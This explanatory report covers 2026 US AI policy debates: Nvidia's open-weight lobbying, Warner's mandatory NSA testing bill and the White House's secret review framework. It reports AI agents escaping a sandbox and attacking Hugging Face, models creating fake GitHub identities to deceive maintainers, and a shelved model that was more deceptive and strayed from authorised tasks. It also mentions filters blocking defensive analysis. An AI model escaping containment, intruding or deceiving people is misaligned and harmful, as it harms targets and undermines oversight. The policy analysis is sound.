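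Huang was right that a company running a model on its own machines does not have to send any data to China. But nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and find everything it has learned to do, so running a model privately does not remove every risk. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, said in November that risks remained when companies ran Chinese models on their own infrastructure, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026).

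### The open letter

On July 24, in his first post on X, Huang shared Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a three-page open letter to policymakers. Willison wrote in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that Microsoft had "shepherded" the letter, though much of the press treated it as Huang's.

The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the French AI company Mistral and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI backed the letter within two days, Semafor reported, and Google had also signed by July 27. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 names by August 3, including Amazon and SpaceX but still not Anthropic.

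Altman and Huang therefore came to Washington as heads of companies that had signed the same letter. OpenAI was an unlikely supporter. It had released some open-weight models, but it made its money from closed ones, and its executives had publicly expressed doubts about open weights.

The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to help startups and researchers get computing power. They argued that open models make AI cheaper and keep customers from becoming dependent on one supplier. They also defended distillation as a widely used technique and wanted narrower legal measures against companies that used it unlawfully. Kratsios had just accused Moonshot of distillation, so the signatories had reason to fear a broad crackdown on it, though Willison found that passage surprising.

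They did not mention China, Moonshot or the Hugging Face breach. Most of their arguments were for open-weight models in general, while the administration was mainly thinking about Chinese ones. The administration could have banned Kimi K3 and still let American companies release whatever they liked. Huang also opposed such a ban, but the letter contains few arguments against it.

The signatories' appeal to openness also awkwardly resembled one by Chinese President Xi Jinping. A week before the letter came out, he had called for openness and global cooperation in AI at a conference in Shanghai, as Lichtenberg noted in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026).

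### Testing the security argument

Nvidia added the breach to its case on July 27, in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*. It described how Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after filters on closed models blocked its analysis. Nvidia concluded that defenders without open-weight models are held back "at exactly the moment speed matters most".

GLM-5.2 is Chinese, which made the example more useful to Huang than the letter had been. If the government had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have lost the model it chose. An American open-weight model might also have worked, but Nvidia's example does not show whether it would have.

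Nvidia somewhat overstated what GLM-5.2 did. It wrote that Hugging Face had used the model to analyse more than 17,000 actions "and contain the intrusion". Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* went further and reported that Hugging Face had stopped the attack after switching to open models. But Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, and the complete log of their actions could not have existed before then. So GLM-5.2 probably did more to reconstruct the attack than to end it. The reconstruction was still valuable, because Hugging Face needed to know what the agents had taken and which credentials to replace.

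A company that sells closed models can also solve the problem Hugging Face faced by relaxing its filters for security teams it has vetted, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face on July 21. But a victim needs that access before an attack begins, and has to trust the provider with evidence that may include the victim's passwords and keys. In this case, a leading provider, OpenAI, turned out to be responsible for the attack. Hugging Face avoided these problems by running a model on its own machines.

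Attackers have the same freedom. The letter's signatories conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Nvidia also acknowledged that people could weaken safeguards or use open models for cyberattacks, but said these risks "are not unique to open systems", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

Nvidia's answer is true but leaves out an important difference: nobody can revoke or update open weights after release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has stressed this and argues that it makes such models harder to control as they grow more capable.

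The breach offers evidence for both men's positions. OpenAI's closed models attacked another company, which supports the signatories' warning that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". But OpenAI was able to shut down the research prototype because it controlled the weights. If thousands of people had downloaded the prototype, OpenAI could have shut down only its own copies.

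Amodei replied to the letter on July 27, saying he had "never advocated" for a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He wanted the government to keep powerful chips away from authoritarian countries, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

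The dispute was over whether powerful open models would help defenders as much as attackers. In cybersecurity they might, since a defender can use a model to find and repair a flaw. Amodei worried that biology would be different. In his statement for Anthropic, he wrote that a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". Hugging Face's experience does not help show whether he was right about biology, because its staff were investigating a computer intrusion.

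Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit from rules that made open ones harder to release. But Amodei's case for testing does not depend on his company's motives. Testers have to find any dangerous ability in an open-weight model before its release, while the developer can still withhold it. Companies could still release the models that passed.

Huang later moved closer to this position. In a closed House session on December 1, he said Americans should be able to use both open and closed models after rigorous evaluation and with appropriate safety protections, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* (2026). The article does not report whether he wanted the government to evaluate the models.

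### What Nvidia stood to gain

Huang was open about his company's commercial interest. "Whenever there's more use, you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers," he told Axios on July 21.

A few large developers control the leading closed models and buy enormous numbers of chips. Open-weight models let many other companies run AI on their own or rented machines, which gives Nvidia more potential customers. These models are also cheaper, so companies could spend more of their AI budgets on hardware. Nvidia makes its own open-weight models, called Nemotron, but it can also profit from a rival's model if people run it on Nvidia's chips.

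Nvidia would therefore have had good reason to oppose restrictions even if OpenAI's agents had stayed in their sandbox. Huang made the commercial argument six days before Nvidia began citing the breach.

### The public hearing Huang declined

Huang turned down Senator Elizabeth Warren's invitation to testify about AI before the Senate Banking Committee on June 11 and offered to host the senators at Nvidia's headquarters instead, Herald Business reported. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026), Warren responded that "the American people deserve answers in a public forum".

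In July Warren criticised Huang again, for dining privately with Republican senators. She said he had found time for "a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago" and a trip to meet Xi, but not for an hour of public questions. She wanted to know why Nvidia sought to sell advanced chips to China and whether Huang had lobbied senators against bipartisan bills to keep those chips from China's military, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026).

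Nvidia's statement about the visit was about open source and American leadership in AI, and did not address Warren's complaint. Her criticism was fair in one respect, because Huang was trying to influence national policy that week in meetings where the public could not hear the questions or answers.

Huang did testify publicly before the committee on December 3. He had resigned in November, and Nvidia's board announced on November 23 that it would reinstate him.

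Senators from both parties questioned Huang about chip smuggling. According to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China but said the company had complied with export controls. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that Alice Huang was a spy and had never given her confidential information. He defended open models only briefly, saying they help researchers examine AI and make it safer.

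### The alliance without OpenAI

The day before Huang's meetings, Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group made up of Nvidia and 36 other companies. Computer Weekly reported that the members included Microsoft and SpaceX, as well as businesses that mainly use AI or protect computer systems, such as the bank Capital One and the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not members. SAN's article reports only that these three companies were missing, though its headline suggests that Nvidia had excluded OpenAI.

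The members planned to share open models, data and security tools, so that defenders could inspect and run them without relying on one supplier. Nvidia also released open-source software meant to make AI systems' behaviour easier to test and trace. Such tools might have helped Hugging Face in July, but they would have done little to address the causes of the breach, which lay inside OpenAI.

J.B. Branch of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen criticised the alliance on these grounds. He said in the group's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* that the breach should end "the illusion that voluntary industry initiatives are a substitute for government oversight". He wanted Congress to require safety tests, independent audits and incident reports, and to let regulators remove dangerous systems.

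OpenAI had not joined the alliance, so the alliance could hardly replace rules for OpenAI. But Branch's last proposal would work much better for closed models than for open ones, because a regulator could not retrieve open models that people had already downloaded.

### Did the government restrict Chinese models?

By late November, the administration had not restricted Chinese open-weight models or punished the companies that made them. Over the summer, it had told leading developers that open-weight models would not go through the voluntary government tests. This was the opposite of what Amodei had asked for, and AsiaOne's *Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in Washington* (2026), another Reuters story, described it as a win for Nvidia.

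Huang's lobbying may have helped, but the administration had other reasons to hold back. A White House official called "strong support" for open-weight models a long-standing policy, and officials did not want to anger the industry or Beijing. Trump hosted Xi at the White House in September. People familiar with the matter later said that Trump and Vice President JD Vance had personally intervened in the decision to reinstate Huang, partly because they saw him as a protector of American open-weight models.

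The scandal over Huang's private life renewed pressure for a harder line on China. In November the Treasury and Kratsios's office discussed requiring American companies that used Chinese AI to say so on their websites, though it was unclear whether the plan had much support within the administration. Airbnb, for example, uses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba in its customer service agent. Airbnb said it used only a few Chinese models and ran them through approved American providers.

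Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted to go further and bar federal agencies and their contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. They also wanted American developers of open-weight models to get more computing power, as Huang and the other signatories had requested in July. In October, the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. Reuters had found in September that even a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

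## What did Warner want from the companies and the administration?

Senator Mark Warner wanted AI companies to give the National Security Agency access to their most capable models at least 21 days before release. He also wanted the Trump administration to explain when and how it would restrict a model, and to work with Congress on a law to replace its case-by-case decisions. Warner proposed the 21-day rule just before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

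### The bill of July 21

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate on July 21, would require companies to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center early access to frontier models by providing their weights and the software needed to run them. A new board, with members from five agencies and from outside government, would develop tests to decide which models count as frontier models.

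| | June order | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Those that are, or could be modified to be, very good at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | At least 21 days before the model goes on the market |
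| Penalty for refusing | None | At least $100,000 a day |
| Approval needed for release | No | No |

After testing a model, the NSA would send the company security guidance, which the company could ignore. In *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding called this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". It also noted that Warner had not specified what would happen if the NSA needed more than 21 days, or how a company could dispute the results.

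The penalty clause is oddly drafted too. A company would break the law by failing to give access, but it would be fined for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance. On a literal reading, a company that handed over its model late could keep paying until the NSA sent its guidance, and the NSA would have no deadline for sending it.

A company would have seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access before the government could act against it. OpenAI could do this with a closed model, but the developer of an open-weight model could not withdraw the copies people already had. The testing rules make no exception for open-weight models, so when Warner met Jensen Huang on July 28, he was already on record as wanting the most capable ones tested.

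After that meeting, Warner said he was not sure anyone could put the genie of open models back in the bottle. This is weak evidence that Huang had changed Warner's mind, because Warner had used the same image about AI in general a week earlier, in the speech his office published as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026).

### From voluntary to compulsory

On June 2, seven weeks before he introduced the bill, Warner said he was "strongly supportive" of having the NSA evaluate models in voluntary partnerships with their developers (*Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order*, 2026). He said that the Intelligence Committee had put a provision for this in each of its last three annual intelligence bills, but that Trump's allies had rebuffed it in 2024 and 2025.

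He also warned that the administration might use early access to press companies into changing their products or terms of service for partisan or legally questionable ends. He had in mind a recent case in which the administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models. Afterwards, in March, Warner and five colleagues questioned six AI companies about their dealings with the Pentagon, according to his office's *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies' Engagements* (2026).

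Warner did not explain in his July speech why voluntary testing was no longer enough. One possible reason is Anthropic's Mythos. On June 11 he said that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had told him the model broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. No agency has publicly confirmed this. Later in June, the administration also restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI without a published standard.

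In the speech, Warner compared AI with social media, which he said Congress had left alone until the harm was obvious. He described his aim as "not slowing innovation but guiding it".

### The rest of the package

The testing bill was one of six that Warner announced that day. Some of the others would affect Altman's and Huang's companies more directly. His data centre bill would deny many AI data centres a tax break that lets businesses immediately deduct much of the cost of new equipment, unless the data centres met a high environmental standard. OpenAI needs those data centres, and Nvidia sells the chips used in them.

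Another bill might have helped OpenAI. According to Warner's office, it would create a way for trusted AI agents to use major online platforms on a customer's behalf if they protected the customer's data and interests (*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026).

Warner was running for re-election in Virginia, which has more established data centres than any other state, and had made AI a defining issue of his campaign. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) reported that he had rejected calls from the left for a moratorium on building data centres. His proposals were therefore less hostile to the industry than some in his party wanted.

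The testing bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents* (2026). In early August, AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) still listed no co-sponsors for the bill and no action since its introduction. Warner had worked with a Republican, Thom Tillis, on a 2024 bill about tracking AI incidents, but he introduced this one alone. King & Spalding thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

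### Would the bill have prevented the breach?

In a statement that Reuters reported on July 23, Warner said the breach was "precisely why we need secure testing" and that government agencies should take part and have visibility from start to finish. He also spoke with OpenAI employees after the company's disclosure, but has not said publicly who they were or what they told him.

His bill would not have provided that visibility. The 21-day rule applies to models a company is about to put on the market, and OpenAI says it never intended to release the research prototype. The NSA would have received GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and might have learned how well the model could hack. But the agency would have had no right to watch OpenAI's internal tests, during which the agents escaped.

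Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, identified this weakness in pre-release testing generally. Common Dreams quoted him as saying, "We cannot rely solely on testing models just before commercial release." He also worried about relying on companies to volunteer safety information.

Warner's bill would set up a confidential, voluntary system for reporting incidents, modelled on the one used in aviation, where companies report problems so that others can learn from them. OpenAI could have used such a system to report the warnings it had in May and June, but it might not have done so, because some of its staff did not recognise them as serious.

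### The Gillibrand letter

Warner then turned to the administration's conduct, joining Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff in signing a letter led by Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York. The senators sent it on August 3, according to CyberScoop, and Warner's office published it the next day. They addressed it to the four officials Altman reportedly saw on his visit, as well as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

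The senators criticised the administration for doing too little about the Hugging Face breach, which they cited as proof that the government "cannot be passive". They also said it had gone too far against Anthropic, and objected to both the June 12 directive against the company and the private negotiations that followed. They accepted that officials may have had real security concerns, but argued that even a justified intervention does harm if companies cannot predict it.

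They asked nine questions and wanted unclassified answers within 30 days. They wanted to know what standard a model had to fail before the government restricted it, which officials made that decision and under what law. They asked whether the Commerce Department would again use export controls against foreigners living in the United States. They also asked what notice a company facing restrictions would get, and how it could submit technical evidence and appeal.

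In a question especially relevant to OpenAI, the senators asked what legal authority officials had to request changes to a model, even informally, when the company might face export controls if it refused. Altman had said in July that OpenAI made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 during its talks with the government. Warner had warned about this sort of pressure on June 2.

The senators wanted Congress to settle these matters by law, but Warner's bill would have settled few of them. It would have let companies contest whether they had to register a model but given them no procedure for challenging the NSA's findings. Its testing rules would not have limited Commerce's use of export controls, so a company could have given the NSA its 21 days and still received a letter like the one Lutnick sent to Anthropic.

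### Does unpredictability drive companies to Chinese models?

The senators argued that American companies and foreign allies would turn to Chinese models if Washington could cut off American ones without notice. They pointed out that one Chinese AI developer's share price had roughly doubled after Anthropic's models went offline. They also cited Hugging Face, which had used a Chinese model to investigate the breach because American ones refused to help.

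Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought this missed the main reason. "Cost and fine-tunability are the drivers of Chinese AI adoption," he told Gioino (2026) for *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*. Companies can download a Chinese model and fine-tune it, or adapt it to their needs, for much less than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google charges for its best closed model. He agreed that the administration's "helter-skelter approach" made matters worse.

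The evidence favours Bresnick. Moonshot undercut Anthropic on price, and Coinbase had switched to save money. DoorDash planned to move routine analysis to cheaper Chinese models but keep its most sensitive work with an American provider. A general fear of losing access to American models is hard to reconcile with that plan. A jump in one company's share price is evidence of investors' expectations rather than customers' behaviour. The developers' own filters blocked Hugging Face's staff. The senators suggested that American developers were "overcorrecting" under government pressure, but gave no evidence that this had caused the refusals.

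Their argument is stronger for customers who need a model available every day. A hospital or an allied government might pay more for an American model but still hesitate to build on one that could become unavailable in an evening, as Fable 5 did. Chinese suppliers are not necessarily safer, because Bresnick said there was already talk of China denying foreigners its most advanced models. A company could keep running the weights it had downloaded, but might not get the next version.

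### September: the race with China and a second bill

In a September 15 interview with Geoff Bennett, Warner argued that the United States could make AI safer without losing the race to China (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026). By then, AI researchers had resigned over safety concerns and some industry leaders were calling for stronger oversight. In July, by contrast, President Trump had worried that too many restrictions would leave the country in second place.

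In the July speech, Warner had argued that the United States would lead by building "the most trusted" models as well as the most powerful, because people adopt a new technology when they have confidence in it. A 21-day wait would also be short compared with the months a developer spends on a major model. But the rule would burden American companies more than Chinese ones. A Chinese company selling in the United States would have the same legal duties, but American officials would struggle to collect a fine from a developer in Beijing or make it hand over its weights.

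On September 24 Warner and Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would require companies to test new models for safety and security before releasing them, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*. Warner told Virginia reporters that "it feels like this issue has arrived", but said of the bill, "Probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing."

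The following Tuesday, he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas objected. Cruz also chairs the Commerce Committee, which had Warner's July bill, so he could hold up both.

Talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had also stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce one before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Warner said on October 1 that he would keep pushing for a bill. Two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, had just passed the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). He could evidently still get bills through a Republican Senate if no one objected strongly enough to block them.

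### What could a private meeting get him?

A senator in the minority party can get information quickly through a private meeting, and he needs nobody's permission to hold one. An executive may also speak more freely in private about an unreleased model or an unfinished investigation. Warner's conversation with Rudd is the best example of what he could learn this way, and his committee's oversight of the NSA gave him access that most senators lack.

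Warner could not make Altman or Huang answer questions, and outsiders have no record of what they told him. The visible benefit of the July 28 meeting went to Huang, whose argument a senior Democrat afterward called compelling. Warner may have benefited less visibly, by getting technical advice or a sense of which rules the companies would accept. OpenAI could conceivably have supported his July bill, since Altman opposed laws requiring government approval of models and the bill did not require it, but there is no public sign that Warner obtained that support.

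A hearing would have put the answers on the record, but Warner, as a minority senator, could not call one. According to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), Josh Hawley, a majority senator who chairs a subcommittee, opened an investigation in September into OpenAI's handling of the breach. Altman declined Hawley's invitation to testify.

The August letter publicly committed five senators to specific questions, which reporters and companies could repeat, but the senators could not enforce their 30-day deadline.

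Warner wanted compulsory testing, which required a law, and his best chance of passing one was probably the annual intelligence bill. He helps shape that bill as vice chairman of the intelligence committee, and it needs Republican votes to leave the committee. The fiscal 2025 bill already provides for the NSA centre that would receive models under his July bill. Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) announced in May that the committee's version for fiscal 2027 would create opportunities for testing models before deployment. But Warner had described the committee's earlier testing provisions as voluntary, so he would still have had to persuade Republicans to make testing compulsory.

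## What testing framework did the White House finish, and how has it been used?

The White House finished its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models by the August 1 deadline, but it has not published the text. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on a closed meeting on August 4. Sam Altman has confirmed that the government reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before its release in September. OpenAI shelved the next version later that month based on its own tests.

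### The announcement and the meeting

On Monday, August 3, a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that talks with the industry about next steps had begun. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the administration would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

Gioino reported, citing Politico, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had read a draft and sent back edits in late July. OpenAI was therefore commenting on the government's rules around the time it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The official said the administration was dealing with "many more" companies than these three but did not name them.

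The next day's meeting was for staff rather than chief executives. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross's office was to host it, according to The Information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia took part, along with some smaller companies. But only a handful were in the room for the discussion of the framework itself, according to a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Those who came agreed to the arrangement.

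The agencies may have met their deadline with a document they still expected to revise. Forlini described the companies as reviewing a "current draft" and reported that they had raised the idea of a further event.

### Anthropic's disclosure

The week before the meeting, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta disclosed a similar case the week of the meeting. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model reached the internet because Irregular, an outside testing company, had set up the test incorrectly. The model then broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes.

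Irregular described this as the same type of mistake that Anthropic had disclosed, and stressed that it was not a sandbox escape. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had escaped their sandbox by exploiting unknown flaws. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but it did not help the companies whose systems the models entered.

There is little evidence that the disclosures changed the meeting's agenda, though they made the meeting look more urgent. Rozen's *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* presented the meeting against that background, but Rozen's sources expected it to focus on measuring models' hacking ability, which the June order already required. The invitation described by The Information mentioned only next steps for the framework and an unspecified related event. None of these accounts mentions new rules for containing a model during a test.

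The UK's AI Security Institute reported that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to deceive people who maintain software there. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, but it still does not fully understand why they acted against real targets. An American agency running similar tests would need to guard against the same behaviour.

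### What is known of the contents

The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, people briefed on the meeting told Axios. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". It excludes open-weight models, and a separate clause rules out interpreting the framework as a restriction on them after release.

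This definition differs slightly from the June order, which used hacking ability as the test, because "national security risk" could also include help with biological weapons. The framework excludes open-weight models, so it does not cover Kimi K3 or the other Chinese models that worried the administration most. A Chinese developer would probably not have volunteered its model anyway, and American agencies can download one once it is released. But an American company could also release a powerful open-weight model without a review.

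During the review, which can last up to 30 days, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean that the developer's own staff would have to limit their use of a model while the government examined it. That would be a significant change, because OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing. But "employees" could equally mean government employees. That reading fits better with the storage and logging rules, and the June order requires protection against insiders.

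Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That makes the results more relevant to what customers will use, but it leaves out internal models like the research prototype. Companies with less advanced models will probably not be included.

Officials from several agencies carry out the review, with no single office in charge. Reuters reported that on August 3 OpenAI renewed its June request for a bigger role for the Commerce Department's AI specialists, pointing to China's more centralised strategy.

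The administration has not published the framework, the benchmark or the threshold. As The Next Web pointed out, only the benchmark and the threshold are classified.

| Part | Status | What outsiders do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking benchmark | Classified | The tasks and how the government scores them |
| Threshold for a covered model | Classified, but officials may share it with developers | How good at hacking a model must be |
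| Framework text | Unclassified but unpublished | The exact definitions and confidentiality terms |
| Trusted partners | Undisclosed | Who they are, and whether foreign governments can qualify |
| Reporting | Undisclosed | How the government reports results, and whether any become public |

The administration also had not said which models were likely to be covered or when testing would begin, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

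### The argument over secrecy

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

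Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually wants less regulation than that group, was just as unhappy. He called the process a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted a civilian agency to oversee AI, "where it can be seen and questioned".

Smaller developers worried that customers might come to prefer closed models that the government had reviewed, and treat them as officially approved. Companies that work with open-weight models did not know whether they could submit one voluntarily. But the exclusion spares them a review that could delay a release by weeks.

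The White House official said that documents being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", but did not explain why they would not be shared more widely.

The case for keeping the benchmark itself secret is stronger, and Campus Technology accepted that some of the secrecy might be unavoidable. A developer could train its model on the tasks if it knew them, which would make the score meaningless, or aim to stay just below a known threshold to avoid a review. If the tasks used unrepaired flaws, publishing them would also help attackers.

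The Hugging Face breach supports this argument, because OpenAI's agents got their ideas about the scorer from ExploitGym's published description. A secret test would have given them less information, though they might still have searched for clues.

These reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework. The government could publish its definitions, its confidentiality rules and the names of the offices involved without revealing any test questions. It could also publish some results, such as those from the UK institute's hardest simulated corporate network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on that network, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attempts before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). These scores show how quickly OpenAI's models improved between July and November,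 and they would not help anyone attack a company.

### The review of GPT-6 Astra

Altman called the government's review of Astra a "productive process" in an interview that Axios published on September 3. He was at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick interviewed him in front of technology and commerce ministers. His tone had changed markedly since June, when he complained about how the administration handled GPT-5.6. He also said working closely with government safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved.

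OpenAI began a phased release of the model, GPT-6 Astra, the same day (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). September 3 was exactly 30 days after the White House meeting, so the government could have had the full review period if OpenAI handed over the model immediately, but the dates of the review are not public. In the interview, Altman did not say what officials had tested, what they had found or whether OpenAI had changed anything as a result.

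More is known about OpenAI's own decisions. Astra was the first model the company rated "critical" for hacking ability, a level that requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI had paused the model about a month earlier because it triggered safety protocols, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. This may have been the two-week pause in Astra's training that OpenAI described in August.

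OpenAI, not the government, assigns the "critical" rating, using its own safety policy and tests. The NSA's director sets the threshold for a covered model, so a model could meet one standard but not the other. Astra probably met both, since a model that its own developer considers dangerous is the kind the June order was written for, but no official has confirmed this.

Altman also had reason to be polite about the review, because OpenAI had more models coming and the officials who had just examined Astra would presumably examine those too. His remark is good evidence that the review did not seriously delay the release, but weak evidence that it was thorough.

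### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

News broke on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Hale (2026) covered the decision the next day in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

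The government had no known part in that decision. Its benchmark measures only hacking ability, so it might not have revealed the problem either. What mattered most in July was how likely a model was to attack something without permission, and that could rise sharply from one model to the next even if hacking ability did not improve.

OpenAI deserves some credit for holding back a finished product. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," Altman told CNBC on September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report from the same day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This safeguard depends on executives listening to their staff, which they apparently did not do in the spring.

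OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the model as one for customers' "hardest projects", and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives the company's own assessment of whether the model's hacking ability was critical.

The biosecurity group SecureBio also tested this model before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the kind of detail missing from the government's review of GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio got access on October 26 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With the outer layer of filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests to help evade biological screening, though earlier Astra models had tended to refuse them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public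 release.

The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so customers would probably have been protected anyway. But the report shows that an outside test led to a specific change within three weeks. It is unclear whether the government's reviewers achieved as much with GPT-6 Astra.

### The September accord

On September 29, the day after the news about GPT-6.1, President Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page voluntary accord with six companies. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Greg Brockman, the company's president, signed for OpenAI, and Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

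The signatories promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check whether the controls worked, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports. The text left open the possibility that these steps could later become law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

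The accord is separate from the August framework, under which officials examine models that are nearly ready for release. Under the accord, a company and its auditor examine the company's own controls, which could include those around internal tests. It therefore comes closer to addressing what went wrong at OpenAI, but it gives the government a smaller role.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they agreed to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, cited the recent hacking incidents as a reason not to put "so much faith in self-policing".

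### Clayton's task force

On October 4 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force. Trump named it the Super Intelligence Force because he had just ordered the government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Senators have called it the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence.

Clayton's three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

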